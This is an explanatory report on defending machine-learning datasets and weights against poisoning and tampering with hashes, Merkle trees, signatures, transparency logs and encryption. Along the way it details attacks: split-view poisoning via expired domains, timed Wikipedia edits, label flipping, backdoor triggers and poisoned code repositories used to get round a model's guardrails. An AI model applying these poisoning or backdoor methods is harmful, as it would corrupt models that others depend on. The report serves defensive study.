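# Signed provenance and encryption as defences against data poisoning and model tampering

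## What can be altered, and what hashes, signatures and encryption prove

A machine-learning model learns its behaviour from data. A developer gathers a large collection of examples, runs a training program over them, and saves the result as files of numbers called weights. Data poisoning means adding harmful examples to that collection, or altering examples already in it, to change what the model learns. An attacker can also change the model without touching the data by altering the finished weights or the files distributed with them, which is called model tampering.

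Signed provenance and encryption come from older parts of computer security. Provenance is the record of where data or a model came from and what people did to it along the way. A developer who signs the record lets others check that nobody has changed it since. Encryption makes the files unreadable to anyone without the key. The two defences have different aims, which *AI Integrity* (Banerjee and Aarne, 2026) describes in the field's traditional terms. Confidentiality means keeping information secret, and integrity means keeping it authentic and uncorrupted. Keeping a dataset secret is neither necessary for its integrity nor enough to ensure it, because secret data can still be poisoned.

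### Who can alter what, from collection to loading

Take a company that trains a language model to write software, and a bank that later downloads the model.

The company's curators start by copying text and code from the public web, so anyone who can publish there can try to influence the model. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), the attack taxonomy of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), cites an estimate that a model with 520 billion parameters may need 11 trillion tokens (the word fragments that language models read) for efficient training. No staff can check that much by eye. In 2025 a security researcher known as Pliny the Liberator put malicious text into public code repositories. Banerjee and Aarne report that the developers of the Chinese model DeepSeek R1 trained it on that text, and that users could then get round its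 safety guardrails.

An outsider of this kind cannot control whether the text survives filtering or has the intended effect. But the attacker does not need much text, since Anthropic researchers planted a backdoor, meaning behaviour that appears only when a chosen trigger is present, with 250 documents. An attacker can also act after the curators have finished, through split-view poisoning. Many curators publish a dataset as a list of web addresses, and an attacker can buy some of the listed domains and change the pages, so that people who download the dataset later receive content the curators never saw.

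Next the company pays people to label examples, write sample answers and rate the model's output. A dishonest annotator can mark insecure code as good. Keeping attackers away from the labels does not fully prevent poisoning, because in clean-label poisoning the attacker uses only the content of the examples and does not control their labels. Most data for this later stage of training are private, so Banerjee and Aarne expect the attacker to need inside access, except where a company trains on its users' ratings and outsiders can vote bad answers up. An insider can also read the company's filtering code and write poison that passes it.

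Any administrator or intruder with write access can edit the data in storage, and someone positioned on the network can edit them in transit. During training, an attacker who alters a code library, or even the random number generator, can plant a backdoor without changing the dataset, and whoever operates the computers can access their memory.

The company then uploads the weights to a public hub. A thief with the account password can replace them there, and the hub's staff, a mirror site or a network attacker can replace the copy the bank downloads. After the download, an administrator at the bank can still change the file before a program loads it.

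Banerjee and Aarne rank crude edits to weights, such as setting many to zero or adding random noise, as a lesser threat. Developers save copies of a model throughout training and log its error at each one, so a sudden jump in error stands out. This helps the company but not the bank, which has no such log. Banerjee and Aarne worry more about a model swap, in which the attacker trains a poisoned model separately and replaces the whole original with it. They recommend checksums of the weights and signatures on each saved copy to guard against this.

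### Adversarial inputs

A third attack, the adversarial input, leaves both data and weights unchanged. The attacker designs an input to make a finished model go wrong, such as a slightly altered stop sign that a car's vision system reads as a speed limit, or a web page with hidden instructions for a language model that will read it. Vassilev and colleagues place these attacks at the deployment stage and poisoning at the training stage. Every file on the bank's disk is exactly what the company released, so a defender has no alteration to find.

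To use a backdoor, an attacker must first influence training or the weights to plant the behaviour, and later get the trigger into the model's input. Signing can help defend against the planting, but it does not stop the trigger from reaching the model.

The NIST taxonomy also uses the term "model poisoning", which covers more than tampering. It includes models that a supplier built maliciously from the start, and the supplier can truthfully sign such a model as its own.

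### The basic tools

A hash, or digest, is a short, fixed-length value that a program computes from a file. SHA-256, a common hash function, turns the word "hello" into 64 hexadecimal digits beginning 2cf24dba, and "Hello" into 64 digits beginning 185f8db3. A terabyte of text also yields 64 digits, and nobody knows a practical way to make two different files with the same SHA-256 digest. A curator who records a dataset's digest can recompute it later to check whether the file has changed. This works only for someone who has the right digest to start with, and an intruder who can replace a dataset on a website can usually replace the digest printed beside it.

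For a collection of files, the developer writes a manifest, which lists the files with the hash of each. For very long lists, developers can use a Merkle tree. With four records A, B, C and D, a program hashes each one, then hashes the first two digests together and the last two together, and then hashes those two results into a single value, the root. Changing any record changes the root. To check that C belongs, unchanged, to the collection the curator fixed, someone needs only C, the digest of D, the combined digest of A and B, and the root. For a million records, the check takes about twenty digests.

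A digital signature also links a file to a person or organisation. The company generates two linked keys, keeps the private one and publishes the other. It signs its manifest with the private key, and the bank checks the signature with the public key. An attacker who changes one weight can recompute the hash and update the manifest to match, but cannot produce a valid signature for the new manifest without the private key. The bank learns whether the holder of that key signed exactly these bytes. The Open Source Security Foundation, an industry group, has a format for signing models this way.

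The bank still has to know whose key it is. A certificate is a statement, signed by an organisation called a certificate authority, that a given public key belongs to a given name. Web browsers use certificates to recognise a bank's website. *AMP* (England, Malvar and colleagues, 2020), a Microsoft design for authenticating news media, distinguishes integrity from provenance. Integrity means that nobody has altered a file since someone signed it. Provenance requires tying the signer to an identity that the user knows and trusts, so a valid signature from an unknown key establishes integrity but not provenance.

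A transparency log helps detect the use of stolen signing keys. It is a public, append-only record of signatures or statements that anyone can monitor to see what a key has signed and in what order. Operators usually keep the entries in a Merkle tree and publish its root, so changing an old entry produces a mismatch. If a thief signs a tampered model with the company's key, the bank's signature check passes. But if the bank also requires a log entry, the thief must add one. The company, which monitors the log for its own name, then sees a release it never made, though some users may already have loaded the file.

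Encryption keeps a file unreadable to anyone without the key, but on its own it is weak protection against changes. Many encryption methods combine each bit of the file with a bit from a secret stream, so flipping a bit in the encrypted file flips the same bit in the decrypted file. In standard text encoding, the characters 0 and 1 differ only in their last bit. If a file labels each training example 0 or 1, an intruder who knows where a label is can change it by flipping that one bit in the encrypted file, without being able to read the file.

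Authenticated encryption also detects changes to the encrypted file. The program computes a tag from the encrypted file and the key, stores it with the file, and refuses to decrypt if the tag no longer matches. If the tag matches, nobody without the key has changed the file, and the encryption prevents them from reading it. But anyone with the key can make a valid tag, so when ten colleagues share a key, the tag cannot show which of them made an edit.

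An attestation is a signed statement about an artifact, and it can record how a model was made. The company might sign one stating that the weights with digest X came from running the code with digest Y on the dataset with digest Z. The bank can check who signed the statement and whether the files match the digests in it, but it has to trust that the company really ran that code on that dataset.

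A trusted execution environment (TEE), a hardware-isolated area that shields running code from the machine's operator, can reduce the need to trust that operator. The hardware hashes the code as it loads and signs the result, so a remote user can check which program is running. A company using rented computers could withhold the key to its encrypted dataset until the hardware had confirmed that only the agreed training program was running. That program would still train the model on any poisoned data in the dataset.

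### Which tool works against which attack

The table treats each tool separately and assumes that someone performs the check. Log entries and attestations can also expose a changed file because they contain hashes. A tool marked "detects" prevents a changed file from being loaded only if the loading program refuses files that fail the check.

| Attack | Hash or Merkle root | Signature with certificate | Transparency log | Encryption | Authenticated encryption | Attestation | TEE |
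|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before signing: poisoned web page or dishonest annotator | No effect | No effect | No effect | No effect | No effect | No effect, though it may record the source | No effect |
| After signing: intruder edits stored data or weights | Detects | Detects | Detects | No reliable effect | Detects | Detects | No effect |
| After signing: attacker swaps a model and the hash printed beside it | No effect | Detects | Detects | No reliable effect | Detects | Detects | No effect |
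| Attacker holds the signing key and signs an altered model | Detects only against an older trusted hash | No effect | Detects if the owner watches | No reliable effect | Detects if the attacker lacks the encryption key | No effect if the same key signs it | No effect |
| Attacker holds the encryption key and alters a signed file | Detects | Detects | Detects | No effect | No effect | Detects | No effect |
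| Machine operator interferes in memory during training | No effect | No effect | No effect | No effect | No effect | No effect if the operator signs it | Prevents, if the hardware holds |
| Outsider copies stored weights to read them | No effect | No effect | No effect | Prevents | Prevents | No effect | No effect |
| Adversarial input to a finished model | No effect | No effect | No effect | No effect | No effect | No effect | No effect |

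A person who misuses a key may be authorised to hold it. Banerjee and Aarne point out that senior executives often have authority to override security controls and can pass off unusual access as a business need. A log helps against such a person only if someone who doesn't report to them reads it.

### How firm the mathematics is

Vassilev and colleagues contrast cryptography, where researchers can often prove security under stated conditions, with defences against attacks on machine learning, which developers mostly adopt because they appear to work. The contrast is broadly fair but somewhat overstates what has been proved about the signatures in daily use. Their security depends on mathematical problems that nobody has found a fast way to solve. Someone who found one could work out private keys from public ones, and the table's row for an attacker who holds the signing key would then apply.

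In the first week of December 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) disclosed in a joint statement that their researchers, while testing unreleased models, had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They described no immediate threat to the public. The weaknesses do not affect NIST's post-quantum standards, which are newer algorithms meant to withstand quantum computers. Both companies plan to move their systems to these standards in the first half of 2027. The names of the affected older algorithms are not public. Sabin (2026) reported in *NSA calls for immediate encryption upgrade after private warnings from frontier AI* that the US National Security Agency (NSA) did not name them.

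The NSA told operators of sensitive government systems to remove several methods it does not approve, including some that developers widely use to sign software. *Feds* (Matishak and Martin, 2026) adds that the NSA does not call those methods broken in its guidance, and that it suggests larger versions of established algorithms, such as RSA with 3,072-bit keys, as a stopgap. A US executive order sets 2031 as the deadline for moving the most important systems to post-quantum signatures.

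Newer schemes can weaken too. In July 2026 Anthropic published an attack on HAWK, a candidate for a future signature standard. According to *LLMs won't break symmetric crypto* (Aumasson, 2026), the attack cuts the security of one version from 128 bits to at most 108. Breaking it would then take roughly a million times less work, though still an impractical amount. Anthropic also improved the known attack on a seven-round version of AES-128, a standard cipher for encrypting files. The real cipher has ten rounds, and Aumasson sees no threat to it.

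A theoretical quantum attack on two post-quantum standards, one of them for signatures, appeared in late November. *AI ‘encryption-breaking’ discovery is not a threat, cryptographers say* (Martin, 2026) reports that it would take far more than 2¹⁰⁰⁰ operations. The outside cryptographers who reviewed the attack advised combining schemes built on different mathematics, so that breaking one does not defeat them all. For someone who signs datasets and models, that could mean putting two signatures on each manifest and using a format that allows the algorithm to be changed later. Encrypted weights need attention sooner, because an adversary can copy them now and wait for a way to decrypt them, and the owner cannot re-encrypt the stolen copy.

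### VAMP and its origin in news media

The idea of combining these tools into one system for machine learning came from work on fake video. England and colleagues argued in 2020 that programs for spotting synthetic media were "destined to fail" as the fakes improved, and proposed certifying genuine material instead. In their system, a publisher writes a manifest with hashes of the video, signs it, and registers it in a shared ledger. A group of media organisations governs the ledger, which runs partly on trusted hardware. The ledger returns a signed receipt, so a browser can confirm the registration without querying the ledger. Project Origin, an alliance of the BBC, CBC, Microsoft and the *New York Times*, used the system.

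In 2021 the Microsoft researchers Stokes, England and Kane extended the design to datasets, training software and models. They described the result, VAMP, in *Preventing Machine Learning Poisoning Attacks Using Authentication and Provenance*. Their argument against poison detection resembles the one against detecting fakes. Detectors examine either a trained model or the data during training, and because they rely on statistics, they produce false positives and false negatives, which a hash comparison does not do at any such rate. A detector that wrongly flags one clean document in a thousand raises a million false alarms over a billion documents.

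In VAMP, the dataset's creator signs a manifest for the training data, and the makers of the training software do the same for their code. Before training, the model's developer checks every signature and recomputes every hash. Afterwards, the developer signs a manifest for the model, which the user checks before running it. A manifest can also refer to earlier ones, which links a fine-tuned model (one trained further on new data) to the original. The ledger records the order of publication, which a signature alone cannot reliably establish because a signer can set a computer's clock to any date.

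Stokes and colleagues changed little in the media design. They renamed one manifest field, from MediaID to ObjectID, and neither added nor removed any. Datasets raised a problem that video had not, because developers feed examples to a model in small batches and may want to verify each batch as it arrives, but they often settle on the batch size only after experimenting. The dataset's creator would then have to compute a separate set of hashes for every batch size that someone might choose.

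The paper overstates its case when it concludes that if hashes authenticate the datasets, software and model, "the system's integrity is assured." Its own list of attackers includes insiders who alter training data, and an insider who does so before the manifest exists gets a valid signature on the poisoned data. So does a curator who scrapes a poisoned page in good faith. The paper describes a design and contains no trial against poisoned data. For data poisoned before signing, a trial could only have shown that the hashes matched. Statistical detectors make errors, but they examine the content. VAMP therefore replaces them for changes made after signing, where it is much more dependable, but they are still needed for anything earlier.

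## Signing a dataset and checking it as it is loaded

A signature covers a dataset as it was at one moment, so a company has to stop changing its training data before signing them. Its curators copy the data to read-only storage and give the copy a version number. Crawled text arrives unsigned, so the curators can vouch for it only as they received it.

A program then hashes each record together with its label. For the company training a code-writing model, a record might be a function and its label "secure" or "insecure". The program combines the hashes into a Merkle tree and writes the root into a manifest, along with the number of records, the rule for ordering them, the name of the hash function and the version number. The curators sign the manifest and publish it where an intruder in the data store cannot change it, such as in a transparency log. They can also put it in a C2PA credential,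 a signed provenance format that began with photographs and video.

Before training, the loading program checks the signature, recomputes the root from the data on its own disks and compares it with the signed root. If the two differ, the program should stop, because staff can overlook a warning in a log file. The root alone does not show which record changed. If the curators also publish the tree's inner hashes, staff can use them to find which half of the tree contains the change, then repeat the check within that half, finding one altered record among a billion in about thirty steps.

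When the curators correct a label or delete a record, they make a new version with its own root, and the person who made the change signs it, as NSA's *AI Data Security* (2025) advises. Correcting a label takes little computation, since the program recomputes only the hashes between that record and the root. But the old version's signature stays valid, so if the curators removed poisoned data in version 5, an attacker who can substitute files could swap in version 4, which would still pass the signature check. The training job therefore has to specify exactly which version to use.

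### Split-view poisoning

In 2022 most large image datasets reached users without any such check. In *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical*, Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023) measured how cheaply an attacker could have exploited its absence.

LAION-5B, a typical dataset of this kind, is a list of five billion image addresses with captions. The images would fill several hundred terabytes, and privacy and copyright law discourage the maintainers from handing out copies. Each user therefore downloads the images from the original websites, perhaps years after the maintainers made the list. Website owners only lease their domain names, so if an owner stops paying, an attacker can buy the listed domain.

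Carlini and colleagues looked up every domain in ten datasets from two data centres, in May and again in August 2022. They counted a domain as expired if all four lookups failed, then checked whether a registrar was offering it for sale. For $60 a year, an attacker could have controlled 0.01% of the images in LAION-400M (about 41,000) or COYO-700M (about 75,000). With $1,000, the share ranged from 0.01% to 0.61% across the datasets. Old datasets were the most exposed, but new ones were vulnerable too. COYO-700M took nearly a year to collect, and on the day it was released, $1,000 would already have bought control of 0.1% of its images.

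The researchers bought six expired domains from each of these datasets and logged the requests to see whether anyone still downloaded the datasets. They counted a download only if one computer requested at least 90% of a dataset's images on their domains and at least half of its requests were for that dataset. In six months they saw more than 800 downloads that they could have poisoned. Their server returned only a "not found" error.

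The attacker in this scheme cannot change the captions, which are in the list, so the attacker searches the list for captions that mention the desired wrong answer and replaces the pictures paired with them. Carlini and colleagues simulated this on their own copy of LAION-400M and trained a model that matches images to text. With 1,000 replaced images, about one in 400,000, the model gave a chosen picture the chosen wrong label 60% of the time. In another test, the same number of replacements made an image-safety filter flag a chosen picture more than 90% of the time. Spending $60 does not guarantee these results, because the attacker needs images with suitable captions, and the researchers drew theirs from domains costing $1,000 in total. They looked for real attacks of this kind in two datasets and found none.

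Hashes stop split-view poisoning. The maintainer computes the SHA-256 digest of each image when first collecting it and adds the digest to the list. The downloader hashes each file it receives and discards it if the digests differ, as they will if the image has been replaced. The digest has to come from the original file. A maintainer who kept no copies and computes digests from a fresh download years later may record the digest of an attacker's image, which downloaders would then accept.

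### What strict hashing discards

Most images that fail the check have changed for harmless reasons. Websites resize pictures, compress them again or upload sharper versions, and each of these changes the digest. Carlini and colleagues had the original files of Conceptual Captions, a dataset of 3.3 million images that they first downloaded in 2018. In 2023, 2.9 million of the images were still available, but only 1.1 million had the original digest. A strict downloader would have discarded the other 1.8 million, more than 60% of those still online, to guard against an attack that the researchers had not found in use. The images that pass are probably not a random sample, since websites that reprocess their pictures would have nearly all of them dropped from the dataset.

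A perceptual hash depends on the coarse appearance of a picture, so a resized copy produces the same value or a close one. COYO-700M came with perceptual hashes to allow for such changes. But this tolerance also makes it easy for an attacker to adjust a harmful picture until its perceptual hash matches the original's, which nobody knows how to do with SHA-256. Carlini and colleagues concluded that stopping the attack without losing so much data would take a new kind of defence.

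The problem mostly disappears for a company that keeps its own copy of what it crawls. Its storage does not resize pictures, so a mismatch there is a real cause for alarm. Strict hashing has a serious drawback only when users have to download the data again from websites the project does not control.

Only some dataset publishers provide cryptographic hashes. Of the thirteen datasets that Carlini and colleagues list, only the face datasets PubFig (2010) and FaceScrub (2014) had hashes of their images before the researchers contacted the maintainers, and PubFig's maintainers had added theirs only in a later version. Four LAION datasets and both versions of Conceptual Captions added SHA-256 hashes afterwards. MMC4, Falcon RefinedWeb and OBELISC came out after the first version of the paper and still had none.

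Users also have to run the check. The researchers examined the six most popular download scripts for PubFig and the six most popular for FaceScrub, and found that only one in each group could verify the hashes. They added a verification option to img2dataset, the tool that made about three-quarters of the requests they logged, but users have to turn it on.

Their proposal also assumes that the maintainers are honest and that nobody has tampered with their list, so the maintainers should sign the list as well. Carlini and colleagues suggest a public log as a further step, so that a maintainer could not secretly give different lists to different users.

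### Frontrunning poisoning

Wikipedia publishes complete copies of itself, and developers train models on them. That rules out split-view poisoning, since every user gets the same file. But anyone can edit an article just before Wikipedia copies it. Even if a volunteer reverses the edit ten minutes later, the harmful text stays in that copy permanently.

The attacker needs to know when the copying program will reach the article. Carlini and colleagues found this easy to predict. English Wikipedia started a copy on the 1st and 20th of each month and announced the start of each one. Several programs then went through the articles in order of ID number at a steady pace, taking nearly a day. If the last copy started at midnight and reached an article at 05:20, and the next one starts at 02:00, the attacker can expect it to reach the article at about 07:20. Most of Carlini and colleagues' predictions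 were within about half an hour of their best estimate of the true time, which was itself uncertain by about half an hour.

They then estimated how many malicious edits would get into the copy. An edit fails if it is made after the program copies the article or if a volunteer reverses it before then. They calculated from 18 months of edit records that about 32% of reversals took more than an hour. For each possible head start, they multiplied the share of edits made before the earliest time the program could have copied the article by the chance that an edit would survive until the latest such time. With the best head start, 6.5% of malicious edits would have got into the copy. In other languages, the figure ranged from 0.95% to 25.3%, with a median of 8.2%.

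These figures measure how exposed the articles were. The researchers made no edits themselves, and they acknowledge that one attacker could not have poisoned 6.5% of English Wikipedia, because the site limits how fast people can edit and blocks abusive accounts. But an attacker who wants to change a few chosen articles needs far fewer edits, and can try again if one fails.

Hashing does not stop this attack, because the harmful text is already in the article when Wikipedia makes the copy. Every user's download matches the copy's digest, and a signature would be valid. The defence has to give volunteers time to find the edit before the copy is hashed.

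Wikipedia could copy its articles in random order over a full day. An attacker would then have to keep an edit in place for hours without knowing when the article would be copied. Volunteers took 2.5 hours on average to detect vandalism, so an edit made at a random time would be visible for roughly a tenth of the day, and about 90% of the targeted articles would be copied without the edit.

Alternatively, Wikipedia could make the copy, hold it for a day, and apply any reversals trusted moderators make in that time before releasing it. Volunteers reverse about half of bad edits within five minutes and 90% within a day, so the wait would cut the surviving vandalism to a fifth. Neither method helps much with an article that few people watch, or with an edit so subtle that readers see nothing wrong.

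### Changing the labels

A hash of the image alone misses a change to its caption. Conversely, LAION-5B at one point came with hashes of each image's URL and caption but not of the image itself, so checking the hashes would not have revealed a replaced image.

In *Poisoned Acoustics*, Dahme (2025) tested how much damage an attacker can do by changing only labels. The data were about 9,600 sound recordings of single vehicles at road junctions in Melbourne, and a small neural network learned to sort them into six types. Cars made up 84% of the recordings and trucks less than 3%. Dahme relabelled 48 truck recordings as cars, half a percent of the dataset, and trained the network three times from different random starting points. On average, the networks classified 95.7% of the trucks in the test set as cars. Overall accuracy was 87.6%, the same as for the network trained on correct labels.

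Overall accuracy is a poor way to detect this attack because trucks are rare. If a class makes up 2.7% of the test data, getting every member of it wrong lowers overall accuracy by at most 2.7 percentage points. Measuring accuracy for each class would reveal the failure, as Dahme acknowledges when comparing safeguards. Dahme also calls the failure undetectable, which is true only if overall accuracy is the only measure checked.

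Some of the paper's numbers are hard to reconcile. The training set contained about 182 trucks, so the 48 changed labels were 26% of them, which makes the result less surprising than "half a percent" suggests. Dahme also reports a run with 192 changed truck labels, more than the number of trucks in the training set. And the network trained on correct labels supposedly almost never mistook a truck for a car. If it had been classifying trucks correctly, misclassifying nearly all of them after the labels were changed should have lowered overall accuracy by about 2.6 points, but accuracy did not change. Perhaps the network was already misclassifying most trucks as something else, such as buses. The experiment makes it plausible that a few dozen changed labels can ruin a network's accuracy on a rare class, but the 95.7% result needs to be replicated on a larger dataset.

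Dahme also tried to plant a backdoor. The network reads each sound as a picture, and Dahme added a small white square to the pictures of the relabelled trucks as a trigger. The trained network classified 94.87% of trucks as cars both with and without the square, so the changed labels had caused all the damage.

Dahme's defence has each stage of the data pipeline sign its output before the next stage uses it. For the finished dataset, a program builds a Merkle tree in which each record's hash is

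SHA-256(identifier ‖ label ‖ hash of the sound file ‖ hash of the picture),

where ‖ means joining the items end to end. Changing one label changes the root, and the training program stops. This would have caught the 48 changes if an intruder had made them after signing. But Dahme's list of possible attackers includes a corrupt labelling company, which would deliver its false labels before the tree existed.

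If identifiers and labels can vary in length, joining them end to end before hashing can let an intruder change a record's label without changing the hash. For example, record 1 with label 12 and record 11 with label 2 both produce the string 112, so an intruder could replace one with the other. In *AI Grinding for Fun and Cryptanalysis*, Naskrecki (2026) used AI agents to look for flaws in published cryptographic designs and listed variable-length fields without boundaries among the recurring causes of failure. Writing the length of each field before the field removes this ambiguity. Designers also usually put a different first byte in front of records and inner nodes of the tree, so that nobody can pass off a pair of inner hashes as a record.

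### One signature for a billion records

A SHA-256 digest takes 32 bytes, so the full list of hashes for a dataset of a billion records takes 32 gigabytes. The root of the tree takes 32 bytes. To prove that one record belongs to the dataset, the curator supplies one hash for each level of the tree. Thirty levels are enough for just over a billion records (2³⁰), so the proof takes 30 × 32 = 960 bytes.

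Such proofs suit someone who wants only part of the dataset. A researcher who takes ten thousand records needs less than 10 megabytes of proofs and does not have to download the other records. Someone loading the whole dataset would need 960 gigabytes of proofs, so it is better to recompute the root or use the 32-gigabyte list.

Instead of signing only the root, which needs one signature, the curator could sign every record separately. Dahme signs with ML-DSA-65, the middle of three strengths of a post-quantum signature standard that NIST published in 2024. Each signature takes 3,309 bytes, so signatures for a billion records would take 3.3 terabytes, about a hundred times as much as the hash list. For short text records, the signatures could be larger than the data.

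| Algorithm | One signature | A billion signatures | Would a large quantum computer break it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ed25519 (elliptic curve) | 64 bytes | 64 GB | Yes |
| RSA, 3,072-bit key | 384 bytes | 384 GB | Yes |
| ML-DSA-65 (lattice) | 3,309 bytes | 3.3 TB | No known practical attack |
| ML-DSA-87 (lattice) | 4,627 bytes | 4.6 TB | No known practical attack |
| SLH-DSA-128s (hash functions only) | 7,856 bytes | 7.9 TB | No known practical attack |

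Signing only the root lets the curator choose a signature scheme on security alone, because the largest signature in the table adds under 8 kilobytes more to the whole dataset than the smallest. Separate signatures would put the curator under pressure to choose Ed25519 for its small size.

That favours the newer algorithms. NIST's October 2026 report, *Transition to Post-Quantum Cryptography Standards* (Moody, Perlner and colleagues, 2026), sets out the move away from the older ones. It deprecates RSA and elliptic-curve methods at all approved key sizes after 2030, according to *NIST IR 8547 Final* (Ivezic, 2026). Companies may still rely on a dataset's signature well after that, because models trained on the data stay in use and developers build others from them.

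Dahme describes the danger as "harvest now, forge later", in which an adversary keeps today's signed manifests and forges new ones once a quantum computer is available. This is less urgent than the threat to stolen encrypted files, because a curator can re-sign an old root with a stronger algorithm before the original algorithm is broken. A dated entry in a public log also helps, because a forger could imitate the old signature but could not insert a false manifest among old log entries unnoticed.

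### The 2026 attacks on cryptography

The theoretical quantum attack of November 2026 concerns the family of lattice schemes that includes ML-DSA, but it does not threaten ML-DSA because of how the designers made the scheme stronger. ML-DSA's security depends on a problem about blocks of numbers with a regular structure. A designer can increase the size of each block, n, or the number of blocks, k. CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026), a statement by a group of outside cryptographers, explains that the new method gains its advantage as n grows. ML-DSA keeps n at 256 and becomes stronger by increasing k, which makes the new attack slower. Even against the weakest version of ML-DSA, the attack requires far more computing resources than older methods that are already infeasible.

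CIRG expects the attack to improve soon but cannot tell whether the improvements will matter in practice. It also mentions slightly faster attacks on such lattices by ordinary computers, which follow from OpenAI's refutation of a long-standing assumption about hard logic problems. It does not estimate how much computation these attacks would need against ML-DSA.

*Answering your questions about Anthropic's lattice cryptography results* (Ryan, 2026) advises people who already use ML-DSA to change nothing for now, because a rushed replacement is more likely to introduce a mistake. On 3 December NIST (2026) said it remained confident in its post-quantum standards and urged organisations to adopt them faster.

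Along with combining schemes, CIRG recommends using the highest security level that an application can support. For a dataset that is signed once, both add little overhead. An ML-DSA-87 signature is 1,318 bytes longer than an ML-DSA-65 signature, and adding a second signature with SLH-DSA brings the total to about 12 kilobytes. SLH-DSA also requires few new security assumptions, since it depends only on hash functions and the Merkle tree already relies on one.

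The July attack on the signature scheme HAWK does not carry over to ML-DSA. SC Media's *AI model discovers cryptographic weaknesses in HAWK and AES* (2026) reports that the attack recovered the key of a deliberately small version of HAWK in under four hours on a 96-core server, but does not extend to other candidate signature schemes. The same project also produced an attack on AES, which is relevant to encrypting datasets rather than signing them. It is 200 to 800 times faster than an existing attack on a shortened version of the cipher, but still needs an impractical amount of chosen data. Anthropic's original announcement, *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026), reports that neither attack affects any system in use.

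No published result from 2026 weakens SHA-256. *AI破解加密传言反转，但OpenAI模型仅用五小时完成高难度网攻测试* (南, 2026) quotes an executive at the security company Tenable who knows of no public evidence that AI speeds up a search for matching files. The executive estimates that a quantum computer making a trillion attempts a second would need about 800 million times the age of the universe to find a file with a given digest. This is consistent with a direct calculation, since a quantum search of 2²⁵⁶ possibilities takes about 2¹²⁸ steps, which would take about 10¹⁹ years at a trillion steps a second.

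Some doubt will remain until the older algorithms in the December disclosures are named. But the two companies' assurance about NIST's post-quantum standards covers SLH-DSA, some versions of which use SHA-256. That is reassuring, although a dataset's tree relies on more properties of the hash function than SLH-DSA does.

### Checking during training

Checking a dataset only before training misses later changes. Training can last for months, and the program reads records from storage throughout, so an intruder could change a file the day after the check succeeds. Security engineers call this a time-of-check to time-of-use problem. Files can also change during the check itself. At 330 megabytes a second, a plausible speed for one processor core, hashing 10 terabytes takes more than eight hours, during which an intruder could alter files that have already passed.

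It is safest to check each record as the program loads it. The program reads the record into memory once, hashes that copy and passes the same copy on to training. If it read the file twice, once to check it and once to use it, an attacker could change the file between the two reads. For a billion records, the list of hashes takes up 32 gigabytes, which a server can hold in memory. After comparing the list with the signed root, the server can look up each record as it arrives. The check works with any batch size, which had been a difficulty for VAMP, and in any order, so the program can shuffle the data as usual.

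Developers often combine datasets from several providers, each with its own signature. Every record then needs a source label so that the program can check it against the right list.

Images need more care because training programs routinely resize, crop, rotate or mirror them. All of these change the hash, so the program has to check it before altering the image. It can then make random changes in memory without signing anything. If the team saves a resized copy to disk, that copy is a new record and needs its own hash. The NSA guidance gives the same advice on permanent changes.

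Checking every record on every pass through the data takes computing time. Gan and Ghodsi (2025) argue in *Sentry* that this tempts developers to skip the check. Their example is GPT2-XL, a language model with 1.6 billion parameters, which takes up to 26 seconds to hash on an ordinary processor. They also point out that some systems load data directly from storage into the memory of the graphics processors (GPUs) that do the training, so the data bypass the ordinary processor and it cannot hash them.

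The Sentry system hashes on the GPU. For models, it splits the weights into blocks of 8,192 bytes, hashes thousands of blocks at once and combines the results in a Merkle tree. A model's layers are scattered across GPU memory, and copying them into one place before hashing would double the memory needed. The best version of Sentry reads each layer where it is, so it needs only 54 megabytes of memory beyond the 8.6 gigabytes that GPT2-XL takes up.

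For datasets, Sentry uses a lattice hash, which adds the records' hashes together instead of arranging them in a tree. For example, if three records had the hashes 47, 81 and 90, and the program kept only the last two digits of their sum, 218, the result would be 18 regardless of the order. Sentry does the same with 64-byte hashes, treating each as 32 separate numbers. As shuffled batches arrive, the program adds each record's hash to a running total for its source. After the last batch, it compares each total with the one signed by the provider of that data.

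This method handles shuffling and mixed sources with very little memory. But the check finishes only at the end of a pass, after the model has already learned from any altered records, and a wrong total does not show which record changed. The team would have to treat the model as provisional until the check passes, and go back to an earlier saved copy if it fails. A hash list takes more memory, but it lets the loader reject an altered record before training uses it.

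The 64-byte total also looks too short, because an attacker only needs to find many altered records whose hashes add up to the right total. David Wagner's well-known 2002 method for finding such sums would take roughly 2⁴⁵ steps against a total of this size if the attacker could alter about a million records, or 0.1% of a billion-record dataset, and vary each one slightly. A rented cluster could manage that. Longer totals would fix the problem but would be slower, and Gan and Ghodsi did not measure by how much.

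Sentry hashes an image after the program has decoded it into pixels and before any cropping or rotation, so the image keeps its hash if someone saves it again in a lossless format. But two decoders can produce slightly different pixels from the same compressed file, and the check would then fail on an untouched image. The provider and user therefore need to agree on a decoder, which would be unnecessary if they hashed the stored file.

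The speedups depend heavily on the hash function and on how the ordinary processor is used. Gan and Ghodsi report that Sentry hashed models up to 269 times faster than an ordinary processor, a figure reached for GPT2-XL with the hash function SHA3. If the 26 seconds is also for SHA3, the time falls to about a tenth of a second. With SHA-256, which many processors have special instructions for, the gain was at most about 30 times on the main test card and 52 times on a larger one. The ordinary processor had 64 cores but hashed each model as a single stream. Spreading a Merkle tree across the cores would have narrowed the gap.

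For datasets, the speedup of up to 180 times covers only the hashing and signature steps. Loading and preparing the data as a whole became up to 27 times faster for 50,000 small images and 10 times faster for 40,000 short texts. In the slowest setting, checking took 41% of the preparation time for images on the ordinary processor and 13% with Sentry. For text, it fell from 76% to 5%. Going from one data source to 128 added 15% to the checking time. The image set, CIFAR-10, is only about 150 megabytes, so the tests are weak evidence for performance on a web-scale dataset, where reading from storage may take longer than hashing.

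Gan and Ghodsi assume that the attacker changes the data or model before it reaches GPU memory, whether on the network, at the hosting site or on the user's own disks. They also assume that the provider's and the user's computers run the signing and checking programs honestly, and that the system linking keys to names is sound. Sentry does not defend against an administrator who can alter the checking program or write to GPU memory after the check. Gan and Ghodsi suggest that GPUs with built-in trusted execution environments could relax the assumption about the user's computer, but they did not build or test that version.

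## Encrypting datasets and model weights

Authenticated encryption keeps outsiders from reading a file or changing it unnoticed, but a training set with false labels still has them after decryption.

Files need protection in storage, in transit and while a computer works on them. Encrypting stored files prevents a thief who takes a disk or copies a backup from reading them, but it doesn't stop an intruder who controls the program that holds the key. In transit, TLS, the protocol behind secure websites, encrypts and authenticates the connection, so nobody on the network can read or replace the weights. TLS protects only the connection, so if someone has tampered with a model on a public hub, users will still download the tampered copy.

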